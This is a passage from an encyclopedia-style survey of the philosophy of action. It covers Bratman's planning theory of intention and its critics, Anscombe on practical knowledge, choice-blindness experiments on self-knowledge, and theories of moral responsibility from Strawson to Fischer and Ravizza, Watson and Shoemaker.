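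Bratman therefore distinguishes intentions from aims that merely guide what someone is doing. In a 1991 reply, Hugh McCann called these aims "settled objectives". A woman who applies for two jobs that start on the same day has two such aims. She prepares for both interviews and wants each to go well, but she cannot yet rent a flat near either office. If she intended to take one of the jobs, she could plan on that basis, but she would have to drop the other application or change her mind.

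McCann objected that Bratman multiplies states of mind that look very like intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simpler alternative, which counts the player's aims as intentions and treats consistency as a presumption that good reasons can outweigh. Others say that the player partially intends to hit each target, much as one can partially believe something. On each of these proposals, the player's aims do not have to fit together as the parts of a plan normally do. So goal-directed, skilful behaviour can occur without the commitments that make up a plan, whatever we call the aims behind it.

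Side effects are also a problem for the Simple View. A man who is paid to pump water into a family's house keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. He seems to poison the family intentionally, although he doesn't intend to. *Contrastive Intentions* discusses a case about a man named Ben and the death of a family, and finds that Ben shows none of three marks of intention taken from Bratman. He doesn't have to work out how to kill the family, doesn't have to avoid options that would save them, and doesn't endeavour to kill them. According to *On trying to save the simple view* (2006), people surveyed about morally charged cases are also much more willing to say that someone did something intentionally than that he intended to do it. But moral disapproval may be affecting how they use the word "intentionally", so this evidence does little to support Bratman's verdict on the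 video games, where nothing moral is at stake.

### Does deciding create a reason?

Bratman thinks that the problem of bootstrapping rules out treating intentions as extra reasons. It seems natural to say that on 11 January Ruth has a reason to go to Bologna that she lacked two days earlier, since she would now defend her choices by pointing to her decision. But suppose that Lisbon had been slightly better, and that she knew this and chose Bologna on a whim. If deciding adds a reason, this reason might be enough to tip the balance. She would then have made a foolish choice sensible just by making it, which is what philosophers call bootstrapping.

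Bratman also thinks that extra reasons would be too weak to play this role. Other reasons can outweigh any ordinary reason, but Ruth cannot intend to go, see that she must pay tonight, and decide that on balance other considerations count against bringing that intention and belief into line. In his view, her intention determines which problems she has to solve and which options she may consider, and is not itself something she weighs.

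The bootstrapping worry still allows some reasons to come from decisions. In the original story, the two courses were equally good, so going to Bologna would have been rational anyway, and it does no harm if her decision now counts in favour of going. Ruth Chang and Ferrero have both defended versions of this idea.

It is harder to say what justifies the norms. In 1987 Bratman defended them on pragmatic grounds, arguing that people who follow them when planning get more of what they rationally want over a lifetime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this defense to rule-utilitarianism, which judges acts by rules and rules by their results, and argues that the defense leads to a dilemma. Suppose that Ruth would do better on one occasion by breaking a norm. If the benefits of the general habit give her a reason to conform even then, her intentions do create reasons, and bootstrapping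 returns. If they do not, she has good reason to maintain a habit that will sometimes make her act irrationally. Bratman in effect accepted the second result in 1987, but later came to think that the norms needed more support.

### Are the norms a myth?

Niko Kolodny argues in "The Myth of Practical Consistency" (2008) that nobody is required to have coherent intentions as such. When someone's intentions conflict, she usually has at least one that her reasons do not support. If Ruth intends both to take the course and to work through June, she will waste money or let someone down. Kolodny thinks that is what is wrong with her intentions, and he sees no need to count inconsistency as a further fault. He has dismissed concern for coherence in itself as a concern for "psychic tidiness".

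Bratman (2016), in *The Rational Dynamics of Planning Agency*, states the challenge himself. People often want things they cannot have together, or want an end without wanting the means, and nobody calls them irrational for it. It is also unclear what is wrong with failing to intend a means if you have no good reason for the end. If a man intends to poison his neighbour and believes he must buy the poison today, but does not intend to buy it, it would be strange to tell him that he ought to be more coherent. The norm does not imply that he should buy the poison, since he can also satisfy it by giving up the murder. But the wrongness of murder gives us a far better reason to want him to give it up than the incoherence of his intentions does.

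Ordinary diaries pose a problem for agglomeration in particular. A busy woman may intend to do each of the forty things in her diary this month while knowing from experience that she will miss at least one. Her intentions taken together are then inconsistent with her beliefs, but it would be silly to give one up at random. Sam Shpall calls this the calendar paradox. It suggests that the norm has exceptions, and Bratman's early statements of his consistency demand included the words "other things equal". Exceptions make it less plausible that coherence is a strict demand of a special kind, though they do not show that the norm is a myth.

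Bratman (2017) answers Kolodny in *Rational Planning Agency* by appealing to self-governance. An agent governs herself only if her own standpoint guides what she does, which is the idea behind his self-governing policies. If Ruth intends to spend June in Bologna and also intends to spend it on the ward, she has no standpoint on where to spend June, whether or not coherence is generally useful. So if she has reason to govern herself, she has reason to avoid the conflict in this case, which the pragmatic argument could not show.

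Bratman extends the argument to stability by comparing one person at different times with a group acting together. The players in a string quartet jointly govern what they do because their intentions interlock. Similarly, Ruth in January and Ruth in June work together if her later intentions continue her earlier ones. He concludes that planners should have a modest bias towards plans they have already made.

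In his review of Bratman's 2018 book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Peter Stone doubts that any such defence was needed. If someone says he intends to become a lawyer but doesn't intend to go to law school, which he knows is required, the natural response is to ask whether he was joking. Stone thinks intentions are for giving coherence to action, just as beds are for sleeping on. This seems right for extreme cases, but people who sincerely intend to file their taxes do sometimes fail to get the forms. Their intentions survive some incoherence, and we can still ask what, if anything, is wrong with the lapse.

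Kolodny can also accept much of what Bratman says about self-governance. If coherence helps people govern themselves, they have a reason to be coherent when self-governance matters. But this is only one reason among others, and a weak one when the conflicting plans concern a mattress and a dentist. Bratman needs the further claim that a planner is under rational pressure to make governing herself over time one of her ends. Without it, his defence explains why coherence is usually worth having but does not show that every incoherent planner is irrational.

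### Long actions without separate plans

Kolodny questions the norms but leaves Bratman's picture of intentions largely alone. In *Rational Powers in Action* (2020), Sergio Tenenbaum questions whether a theory of rational action over time needs intentions about the future as a separate kind of attitude. He starts from the action, which may take years, and treats the pursuit of an end as basic.

Suppose Ruth wants to write a history of her hospital, with no deadline. No single evening off affects whether she finishes, so each evening she reasonably does something else. She never gives up the project or reconsiders it, and she always believes, correctly, that she has time. She violates none of Bratman's four norms on any evening. Ten years later she has written nothing. Tenenbaum holds that someone like Ruth has been irrational over the ten years, although she was not irrational at any moment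 in them. If he is right, no set of rules about which attitudes go together at a given moment can fully describe how to pursue a long project well.

Bratman could say that Ruth should have filled in her plan, for instance by setting aside every Sunday for the book. That is good advice, but skipping one Sunday makes no difference either, so the same problem can arise again. The problem is worst for ends that are vague or atelic, such as health and friendship, because no single meal ruins a person's health and no single missed call ends a friendship.

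Tenenbaum appeals to actions already under way instead of separate intentions about the future. This is close to the idea, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Anscombe and Michael Thompson, that someone who intends to do something is already in the course of doing it, even if she has barely begun. Ordinary English gives this idea some support, since Ruth can naturally say in January, "I'm going to Bologna in June". The idea also fits the fact that people can be in the course of doing something they will never finish, as when a car hits a man crossing the road.

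Some intentions fit this account badly. A man can intend to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, which requires no preparation. He can intend not to get hit by a car on the way home, or to read tonight if there is nothing on the radio, and it is hard to say what action he has already begun. Ruth's case is less clear. In February she has not paid, packed or booked anything, but she has turned down the June shifts. Bratman can explain this easily, since she used her plan to filter her options. Tenenbaum would have to count turning down the shifts as part of going to Bologna, which seems strained, though perhaps no more so than counting buying flour as part of baking a cake.

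*Disjunctivism about Intending* rejects both accounts. It holds that someone who acts with the intention of doing something is either doing it intentionally or trying and failing to do it, and that the two cases share no state of intention.

On any of these views, a person could have the structural complexity Ferrero describes, as long as she takes her present steps in light of the whole they belong to. Ferrero also suspects that an agent could need intentions for some of the jobs Bratman gives them but not others. An agent who could think everything through instantly and effortlessly would not need plans to avoid deciding the same question twice, and one immune to temptation would not need them to keep her resolve. But neither could build a house without putting the steps in order, because neither could act directly on what happens next year.

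## What does an agent know about its own actions?

A builder digging foundations must know that she is building a house to put them where the walls will go. She normally knows this without watching herself, whereas a neighbour who wonders about the trench has to look at the drawings or ask her. This asymmetry is the second feature on Ferrero's list. He says people have a "privileged epistemic position" on their own intentional conduct, which covers both what they are doing and why.

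An agent can know what she is doing without knowing why. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), Velleman describes someone walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly cannot think why. She recognises the street, so she knows she is walking up it. But she may still say that she doesn't know what she is doing, because she has lost the description (say, "going to the dentist") under which she would know both what she is up to and why she is walking.

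### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Anscombe picked out intentional actions by the question "Why?", understood as asking for a reason for acting. If a man knocks a cup off a table and explains that something startled him, he has given a cause but not a reason for acting. "For no particular reason" is a good answer, because someone who gives it accepts that the question applies. Someone who says "I was not aware I was doing that" denies that it applies, and Anscombe concludes that they were not doing it intentionally.

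Her main example is a man moving his arm up and down at a pump. Asked why, he says he is pumping water. Asked why he is pumping, he says he is poisoning the people in the house, whose water someone has poisoned. Asked why he is doing that, he says he wants them dead, for the sake of world peace. Each answer gives a further description of what he is doing and shows what the previous step was for. If the handle is also beating out a rhythm he has not noticed, he will refuse the question of why he is beating it. As with flipping the light switch, which alerted the burglar, what he does is intentional under some descriptions and not under others.

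Knowledge alone does not make an action intentional in Anscombe's sense. In the version of the case where the man is merely paid to pump, he says he was only doing his job and didn't care about the poison. She does not count this as the right kind of answer, so by her definition he poisons the family knowingly but not intentionally. She also asks whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by saying so, which would make them very easy to disown.

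Anscombe says that people know their intentional actions "without observation". She introduces the idea with the example of limb position, since a person can normally tell whether her knee is bent without looking. But Richard Moran (2004), in *Anscombe on 'Practical Knowledge'*, argues that this is a poor model for how people know their actions. Being aware that a knee is bent does not make it bent. And someone who knows that he is painting a wall yellow knows something about the wall, which one would expect him to learn by looking.

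Anscombe thought that an agent knows the public event he is bringing about in a special way. She called it "a mad account" to say that the painter knows only his intention, or perhaps his arm movements, without observation, and sees the rest. When a man goes to open a window and someone asks what he is doing, he replies "Opening the window", which is true only if the window is in fact opening. He may know this better than he knows the movements of his own hands, to which he is paying no attention.

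### The shopping list

To explain how this knowledge differs from an observer's, Anscombe imagines a man in a shop with a shopping list. A detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may match word for word, but they relate to the basket differently. Suppose "butter" is on both lists but the basket contains margarine. The detective should correct the mistake in his record, but the shopper should go back for butter. It would be absurd for him to cross out the word instead. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit.

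Anscombe says that the shopper's mistake is one of performance, not of judgement. This holds only if he was not misinformed. If the shop has never sold butter, he based his list on a false belief, which is an ordinary error about the world.

Moran points out that the comparison also fits knowledge of future actions better than knowledge of what one is doing now, because a shopping list concerns what the man is going to buy. Anscombe herself raised a related difficulty, using the example of a man who directs a project he cannot see. He knows what his workers are doing because he gave the orders, but if they ignore him, it is hard to say what he knew.

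She borrowed from Thomas Aquinas the formula that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". John Schwenkler's *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"* explains it with the example of Vashti, who is moving her hand to crack an egg to make a soufflé for her daughter's breakfast. Vashti's understanding of these steps gives her movements their order of means and ends. Without that order, they would not add up to making a soufflé, much as sounds do not add up to a sentence just by following one another. Her understanding is thus what Aristotelians call a formal cause of the movements, and it does not have to come before them and set them off.

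Schwenkler thinks this leaves out how Vashti's knowledge affects the eggs. He says she uses it to guide what she does. If the mixture separates, she notices and does something about it. For him, knowledge is practical because it helps bring about what is known, and it may rest partly on perception. He also concludes that a human agent can be mistaken about what she is intentionally doing, or fail to know it. Vashti has to work with eggs that may be bad, unlike Aquinas's God, who creates without any pre-existing matter.

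### Ten carbon copies

Many of Anscombe's followers hold the stronger view that nobody does anything intentionally without knowing that she is doing it. Her remark about refusing the question "Why?" suggests a quick argument for this view, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives two reasons to distrust it. First, people say "I didn't realise I was doing that" when they were completely unaware of something, so we can infer little from this reply about someone who suspected what she was doing. Second, anyone who asks "Why are you doing that?" tells the other person that she is doing it.

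A better argument starts from actions that take time. A woman who is writing a letter is still writing it while she cooks a snack. She thinks of herself as writing it and goes back to the desk for that reason, so if she finishes the letter later, it will be no accident. Her thought that she is writing the letter is therefore true, and not by luck, which makes it look very much like knowledge.

In Davidson's counterexample from the 1970s, a man writes on the top sheet of a stack layered with carbon paper, pressing hard to make ten legible copies. He neither knows nor confidently believes that he is succeeding. Davidson says that if the tenth copy turns out legible, the man was certainly making ten copies intentionally.

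Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, recounts Michael Thompson and Will Small's reply that the case is really two cases. In the ordinary one, the man checks the stack when he has finished writing. If only six copies are legible, he takes them out and writes again on what remains. He can know all along that he is making ten copies, even though he doubts that this attempt will produce them all. As Small roughly puts it, he would learn from a faint seventh sheet that he has not finished, not that he has failed. This works because someone can be doing something, such as crossing a road, even if she never completes it.

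In the other case, the man gets only one attempt. Thompson and Small admit that he does not know he is making ten copies, but they deny that he makes them intentionally. They compare him to someone who wins a lottery.

Kirley thinks that this confuses a surprise with a fluke. If you play a game in which you name a number from one to six and win unless a die lands on it, you will win five times out of six. Winning is no surprise, but it is luck, and you do not do it intentionally. A dancer who has performed a difficult step in rehearsal may walk on stage convinced that she will get it wrong. If she gets it right, she is surprised, but she does it intentionally because she knows how to do it. The man with one attempt seems closer to the dancer, provided that he is good at pressing hard enough. If he has no idea how hard to press, Thompson and Small have a better case.

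Schwenkler gives another counterexample that doesn't involve this kind of luck. A man is filling one of several cisterns. He knows that some of them are broken, but not which ones, and his happens to be sound. He controls what he is doing throughout and can say why he is doing it, but he can honestly claim only that he thinks he is filling the cistern.

In 2020 Piñeros Glasscock gave another argument, which does not depend on unusual cases. Suppose a crack is slowly widening in the pipe between a pump and a tank. Eventually the man at the pump is no longer filling the tank, although he still believes he is. A thousandth of a second earlier his belief was true, but he could not have told the difference. Many philosophers think that a belief that could so easily have been false is not knowledge. If they are right, then for a short time the man is filling the tank intentionally without knowing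 it. Bob Beddor and Carlotta Pavese replied that a suitably formulated knowledge requirement escapes the argument, and the dispute continues.

Davidson himself still held that an agent must know what she is doing under at least one description under which it is intentional, so the man with the carbon paper must know, for example, that he is writing. Other philosophers require only that agents know what they are trying to do. These weaker requirements give up some of what made Anscombe's claim interesting, since trying is close to being a state of mind and her claim was about what agents do to things like windows and walls. Still others say that people normally know what they are intentionally doing, under the descriptions that matter to them. This view is compatible with all the cases above and is enough to support the contrast between the builder and her neighbour.

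### Intention as a belief that makes itself true

Philosophers disagree about how agents come by this knowledge. On some theories, an intention is partly a belief about what one is doing or going to do. Paul Grice noticed that "I intend to go, but I might not" sounds peculiar, and people usually announce an intention by saying "I'm going to", which is also how they make predictions. Both facts are easy to explain if intending to go includes believing that one will. It is also easy to explain why a planner's intentions should be consistent with her beliefs, since beliefs should be consistent with one another.

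Velleman's version explains how such a belief could come true. He holds that people have a strong desire to understand themselves, which is closely related to the desire to do what makes sense. He treats this second desire as the agent's own contribution to her action. Suppose a woman thinks that she will go to the shop, and that she will go because of this very thought. Staying at home would make her wrong about herself, so her desire for self-knowledge gives her a motive to go, and once she goes, the thought is true. She doesn't need to observe herself to know what she is doing, because her expectation helped cause her to do it.

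Bratman objected in 1991 that this mechanism would apply to too many beliefs, which he called the problem of promiscuity. People expect to do many things they do not intend to do. If they generally tend to fulfil their expectations about themselves, then a nervous speaker who believes he will mispronounce a name should feel some pull towards mispronouncing it. He may well mispronounce it, but not because he wants his prediction to come true.

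Bratman's absent-minded cyclist intends to stop at the bookshop but does not believe that he will. This is a problem for Velleman's view that intending to do something involves believing that you will do it. A defender of Velleman could say that the cyclist intends only to try to stop, but this seems strained when he has simply decided to buy a book.

Setiya, like Gilbert Harman in his later work, treats an intention as a belief that can guide and motivate action through practical thinking. The nervous speaker does not think about how best to mispronounce the name, so his belief is not an intention. This deals with promiscuity, but it only specifies which beliefs can motivate action and does not explain why they can.

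Any theory of this type also has to show that the belief amounts to knowledge. A man may talk himself into thinking that he can clear a ditch, and then clear it only because he felt confident, but his belief began as wishful thinking. Setiya answers that a person knows what she is going to do if she knows how to do it, because then her success is no accident. This seems right for the woman on her way to the shop. But Kirley's dancer also knows how to perform her step, and she has no belief that she will.

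According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, Davidson thought the best argument against identifying intentions with beliefs was that reasons for intending to do something differ from reasons for believing that one will do it. For example, warm weather gives a woman a reason to intend to swim tomorrow, but it is hardly evidence that she will swim if she has cancelled every previous swim this year.

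### Inferring and deciding

Sarah Paul proposed in 2009 that people infer what they are doing from what they intend. Ruth knows that she intends to go to Bologna in June, and she generally does what she intends, so she can infer that she will go. Ruth does not notice herself reasoning this way, but Paul replies that people draw many inferences quickly and unconsciously. Her account easily explains the case of the carbon copies. The man knows that he intends to make ten copies, but he also knows that pressing hard on a thick stack often fails, so he does not conclude that he is succeeding.

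Critics say that this makes Ruth's knowledge of her own actions too much like her knowledge of a colleague's actions. If she inferred what she was doing from reliable evidence about her habits, she would be treating herself as someone to predict. Peter Carruthers accepts something close to this, arguing that people work out what they are doing by the same processes they use to interpret others, and do better in their own case because they have more information. Paul does not go that far, so she needs another explanation of how Ruth knows her intentions in the first place.

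In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Moran develops an observation by Gareth Evans. Evans noted that when someone is asked whether she thinks there will be another world war, she thinks about armies and treaties rather than examining her own mind. Her conclusion about the war is also her answer to the question about her belief. In Moran's view, people can do the same with intentions. If someone asks Ruth in January what she intends to do in June, she can answer by deciding what to do. Nobody else can find out Ruth's intentions this way, because nobody else can decide for her.

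Moran's account works less well for attitudes that a person already has but would reject. The man who quarrelled with his old friend had resolved, without realising it, to end the friendship. If someone had asked him beforehand what he intended, he would have thought about the friendship, found no reason to end it, and sincerely said that he meant to settle a minor disagreement. He might even have formed a real intention to settle it, but he would have missed the resolve that was about to make his replies harsher. Moran recognises such cases and counts them as estrangement. A person who learns about such an attitude from a therapist knows it only as she might know somebody else's.

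Moran's and Paul's accounts fit together better than either fits with Velleman's. Ruth can know her intention by forming it, and then know from her general reliability that she will carry it out. But this does not explain how she knows what she is already doing. She does not seem to infer that she is packing her suitcase. Schwenkler's account, in which an agent guides her action and notices how it goes, seems closer to the truth.

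### Do people know why they act?

Anscombe thought that knowing what one is doing and knowing why go together, since each answer to her question "Why?" gives both a reason for the action and a further description of it. Experimental psychologists have tested people's knowledge of their reasons more directly, and the results suggest that people know their reasons less well than her account implies.

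In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported a study in which 52 shoppers judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. When interviewers asked for their reasons, no shopper mentioned position, and when the interviewers suggested that position might have had an effect, nearly all denied it. A companion study of 378 people who chose among four different nightgowns also found a bias towards the right.

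Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. They thought people explain their judgements using common assumptions about what makes someone prefer a thing, such as the quality of its material. As evidence, they cited studies in which observers who had only read about a situation guessed the same causes that participants had reported.

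Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, questioned what the stocking study shows. Shoppers probably inspected the pairs from left to right and tended to favour the last one they looked at. If so, position affected their choice only by setting the order of comparison, and a shopper who denied choosing a pair for being on the right was telling the truth. This is a fair criticism of the interviewers' question, but a shopper who said that her pair had the better knit was still wrong.

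The shoppers still knew a good deal about what they were doing. Each knew that she was choosing a pair of stockings and that she was picking the pair that seemed best to her. She could have answered Anscombe's question correctly while she pointed. But she was wrong about what caused her to prefer that pair. People who take Nisbett and Wilson to have refuted self-knowledge in general tend to confuse knowing what one is doing with knowing what caused one's preference. The shoppers' mistake still matters whenever someone defends a choice by citing the merits of what she chose.

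In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson and colleagues showed each of 120 participants fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. Some participants had two seconds to look, some had five, and some took as long as they liked. After certain trials, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. Three times per participant, he used a card trick to secretly hand over the other photograph instead.

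Participants noticed the swap at once in about 13 percent of the 354 trials the researchers counted. The figure rose to about 26 percent when the researchers included people who said later that they had suspected something. The others explained a choice they had not made. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually picked was not wearing any. The researchers found no reliable difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of real and swapped choices. They called the effect choice blindness.

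Members of the same group have since found the same effect with other materials. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Lars Hall and colleagues asked 180 supermarket customers to compare two jams or two teas, and the customers noticed no more than about a third of the swaps. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a questionnaire on moral issues and secretly reversed two of their answers. About 69 percent accepted at least one reversal, and many then argued for the opposite of what they had marked.

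Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, repeated the experiment with faces. Without help, participants detected only about a third of the swaps. When an interviewer first guided them through a careful description of how they had chosen, they detected 80 percent. This suggests that people can often recover more about a choice than they normally do, although the guided description may simply have fixed the chosen face in their memory.

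Choice blindness experiments can show only a limited amount about practical knowledge because they depend on memory. The participants explained a choice after making it, while holding false evidence of what they had chosen, and little was at stake. Nobody doubts that they knew which face they were pointing to as they pointed. The experiments are much stronger evidence that people can explain a past choice fluently and confidently without identifying what led to it.

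### How much of the privilege survives?

People can be wrong about their own actions. The man at the cracked pipe is wrong about what he is doing, and the man who quarrelled with his friend was wrong about why he spoke as he did.

People are usually right about what they are doing, when it is described in the terms they use to guide it, and about what they are doing it for. The experiments don't count against this, and someone who was often wrong about either could hardly follow a plan for an afternoon. But people seem to be at most moderately reliable about what made one option look better than another, and an observer may do as well.

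Moran's kind of privilege is an authority to commit oneself. When Ruth says that she intends to go to Bologna, she is making up her mind as well as reporting on it, and others may then ask her to defend her choice. This authority does not extend to past choices. Saying sincerely that you chose a face for its earrings cannot make it true that you did, though it may affect what you choose next. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson and colleagues (2014) found that people who had accepted a swapped face were more likely to prefer it when they later saw the pair again.

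Authority alone would also not be enough for Ferrero's "epistemic" privilege, because a person can commit herself to a course of action and be very bad at carrying it out. The builder has both authority and skill. She decides what the trench is for, and she can move it if it starts to run where no wall will go. That is largely why she knows better than her neighbour what she is building. Her authority and skill don't give her the same advantage in knowing why she wanted a house rather than a flat, and her sister may understand that better than she does.

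## What does responsibility require of an agent?

Suppose the builder digs part of her trench on a strip of ground beside her neighbour's garden. He wants to know what entitles her to dig there. He can already see that she is building a house, and he doesn't care why she prefers one to a flat. He has no complaint if she shows him a deed that gives her the strip, but if the deed turns out to give it to him, she should stop digging and fill in the trench.

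Ferrero holds that anyone who acts intentionally is open to requests like this. A dog chasing a stranger is not open to them because, although it may have a reason, it cannot grasp it as one. The neighbour is also asking for more than an answer to Anscombe's "Why?", which an agent can answer truthfully with a bad reason.

Asking people for their reasons would be pointless if the answers never affected what they did. Ferrero thinks that people have a basic disposition to adjust their conduct to the reasons that supposedly justify it. If the builder read the deed, agreed that it settled the matter against her, and calmly went on digging just this once, her neighbour might call her stubborn. If she treated every reason this way, he would have no point in arguing with her, however well she talked. People can easily produce reasons, as participants in the choice blindness experiments did when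 they defended choices they had not made. Changing course when a reason fails is better evidence that reasons guide someone than the ability to give them.

The practice also covers beliefs, not only bodily movements. A woman who believes that a colleague is lazy cannot simply decide to stop believing it, as she can decide to lower her arm. But he can still ask her why she believes it, and she should give up the belief if she learns that he has been ill. Ferrero suggests that responding to reasons in this way may be an exercise of agency, perhaps even the main one for human beings.

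### Excuses and exemptions

Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) approaches responsibility through the feelings that go with it. If someone treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but the contempt would make you feel a kind of resentment that the accident would not. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings "reactive attitudes", because they are reactions to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show us. We also feel indignation when someone wrongs a third person, and guilt when we do the wrong ourselves. He thinks these attitudes belong together, so that someone who resented every injury to himself but was never indignant on anyone else's behalf would be abnormally self-centred.

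Strawson then asks what makes people give up resentment, and sorts the pleas that do so into two groups, which philosophers now usually call excuses and exemptions.

An excuse is a plea about a particular injury, such as "He didn't realise", "He was pushed" or "They left him no alternative". If a man who trod on your hand has such an excuse, he remains someone you could properly resent, but he did not show you the ill will that would make resentment appropriate in this case.

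An exemption concerns the agent, as in Strawson's examples "He's only a child" and "He's a hopeless schizophrenic." Such facts give us reason to take what he calls the objective attitude, in which we see a person as someone to manage, treat, train or avoid. This attitude can include fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. If your attitude to a man is wholly objective, you can fight or negotiate with him, but you can't quarrel or reason with him. We can also take this attitude to normal adults for a while, to escape the strain of a relationship or out of curiosity, but Strawson doubts we can keep it up.

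Only exemptions bear on whether someone is a full-blooded agent. When Ruth, the nurse with the plan for Bologna, says she missed a meeting because her train broke down, she is giving her colleagues a reason and asking them to accept it. She is taking part in the practice, and her excuse would make no sense from someone who could not take part in it.

Strawson admits that he is dealing in "crude dichotomies". A man with early dementia may be able to keep a promise but no longer able to manage money, and a fifteen-year-old is neither a small child nor an adult. Strawson also says little about which abilities an exempt person lacks, and so about which abilities a person needs to take part in ordinary relationships. He describes people as incapacitated for such relationships because they live in a fantasy, act out unconscious purposes or are "moral idiots".

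### Control and knowledge

Most theories hold that an agent is responsible for an action only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about what she was doing. Both conditions go back to Aristotle's view that force and ignorance make an action involuntary.

Suppose Ruth gives a patient a harmful dose of a drug. Nobody should blame her if a trolley hit her arm and drove the plunger down, because she lacked control, or if the manufacturer had mislabeled the vial, because she lacked knowledge. But if she gave the wrong dose because she had not read the label, her ignorance does not excuse her, since she ought to have read it.

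It is hard to say why, because when Ruth picked up the vial, it may not have crossed her mind that she was skipping a check. Gideon Rosen argued in 2004 that people are to blame for acting in ignorance only if they are to blame for being ignorant, and that they are to blame for being ignorant only if they knowingly did wrong earlier. Since we can rarely be confident that they did, he concluded that we can rarely be confident in blaming anyone. Others, such as George Sher, deny that blame must trace back to knowing wrongdoing. On their view, it can be enough that Ruth fell short of a standard she was able to meet, and that she did so because of how she thinks and what she pays attention to. This is much closer to how hospitals and courts treat negligence, though Rosen could reply that they are too harsh.

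The knowledge condition requires little insight into one's own motives. The man who unwittingly ended an old friendship did not know that a hidden resolve was making his replies harsher. But he knew he was speaking harshly to a friend over a minor matter, and that is enough for him to owe an apology.

### Responsiveness to reasons

Control needs a more exact account, since a thermostat controls the temperature of a room but isn't morally responsible for it. Fischer and Ravizza (2012) give the best-known account in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of a book first published in 1998. They call the relevant control "guidance control", which an agent has when her action comes from a mechanism that is her own and responds to reasons. A mechanism is the kind of process that actually leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation or an overpowering craving.

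The process need not be so responsive to reasons that the agent always does what she has sufficient reason to do. If it had to be, nobody who gave in to temptation would be responsible. But it is not enough that she would see a reason to act differently and follow it in some possible situation. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* describes a shoplifter who meets this weak requirement but does not seem responsible on that basis, a difficulty known as the problem of strange patterns.

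Fischer and Ravizza therefore treat two abilities separately. Receptivity is the ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity is the ability to turn recognised reasons into choices and actions. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, illustrate receptivity with the purchase of a $50 ticket to hear the Los Angeles Philharmonic, and their example extends easily to reactivity. To test the woman who buys the ticket, we keep the process by which she decides the same and change the price:

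- If the ticket cost $5 million, she would see that this is a sufficient reason not to buy it. She is therefore receptive to at least one reason.
- Suppose that she would see this at $5 million but not at $6 million. Unless she has some story that makes sense of this, her receptivity has no understandable pattern, and she is not responsible even for buying the $50 ticket.
- Suppose instead that she would recognise every price above a certain level as too high. Her receptivity is now regular, as the theory requires.
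- If she would also keep her money at $5 million because the price is too high, she is reactive. For reactivity, one such situation is enough.

The theory thus requires regular receptivity, including receptivity to some moral reasons, but only weak reactivity. A woman who buys a $500 ticket knowing that it costs more than she should spend can still be responsible for her extravagance. Fischer and Ravizza justify the difference by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", so that a process that can react to one sufficient reason to act differently can react to any.

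Mele attacked this claim in 2000. He imagined a man with such severe agoraphobia that he has not left home in ten years and misses his daughter's wedding next door. The man would go out if the house were on fire. The process that keeps him at home can therefore react to one reason for leaving, but this hardly shows that it could have reacted to the wedding. Mele seems right, and Todd and Tognazzini report that Fischer has since argued that the rest of the theory does not depend on the claim.

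Their own objection concerns receptivity. In their example, Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can see that anyone else's pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably cannot see that yours is. If his receptivity still counts as regular, the theory implies that he is responsible for ignoring a reason he could not recognise. If it doesn't, the theory implies that he is not responsible for slapping someone else, such as Jessica, either, although he knows that her pain matters.

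One could reply that nobody is like Tony, since anyone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise them all. If your friend sees why he should not have broken his promise to Jim, but says he cannot see what was wrong with breaking one to Jill, you will think he is being obstinate. Todd and Tognazzini find this plausible, but they change the case so that Tony cannot see anyone's pain as a reason but recognises every other type of reason. They then consider requiring that the agent be able to recognise the reason that actually counts against what she is doing.

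Requiring responsible agents to be capable of responding to reasons could excuse too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) raises this problem for reasons-responsive theories with the example of Othello, who kills his wife Desdemona because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. Suppose he was too jealous or vain to be capable of responding to the reasons against believing this, or against killing her even if it were true. He would still seem accountable for the murder, since people often blame one another for such blindness. A defender of the requirement could reply that jealousy made the reasons hard but not impossible for Othello to see. The defender would then have to explain when a fault of character becomes an incapacity.

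### One kind of responsibility or three?

Some of these disagreements may arise because "responsible" has more than one meaning. In "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996), Watson distinguished attributability from accountability. An action is attributable to someone in his sense when it expresses her values or commitments, so that it reflects well or badly on her. She is accountable when others may also make demands of her and blame her if she fails to meet them. Watson's example is a person who betrays her ideals by choosing a dull, safe occupation over a risky one that would have enriched her life. We might call her choice cowardly, but it may be none of our business to hold it against her.

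David Shoemaker (2011) added answerability as a third kind of responsibility. He agreed with Watson that an action or attitude is attributable to a person if it expresses her deep cares and commitments. She is answerable for it if it rests on her judgement about reasons, so that she could in principle say why she chose it over an alternative. She is accountable for it if others can properly resent or sanction her for how she has regarded them.

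Shoemaker thinks that an attitude can be attributable to someone who is not answerable for it. A mother may go on loving a son who has done terrible things, although she judges that she has no reason to. Her love reveals a great deal about her, so it is attributable to her. But if someone asks her to justify it, she has no reason to give, so on Shoemaker's view she is not answerable for it.

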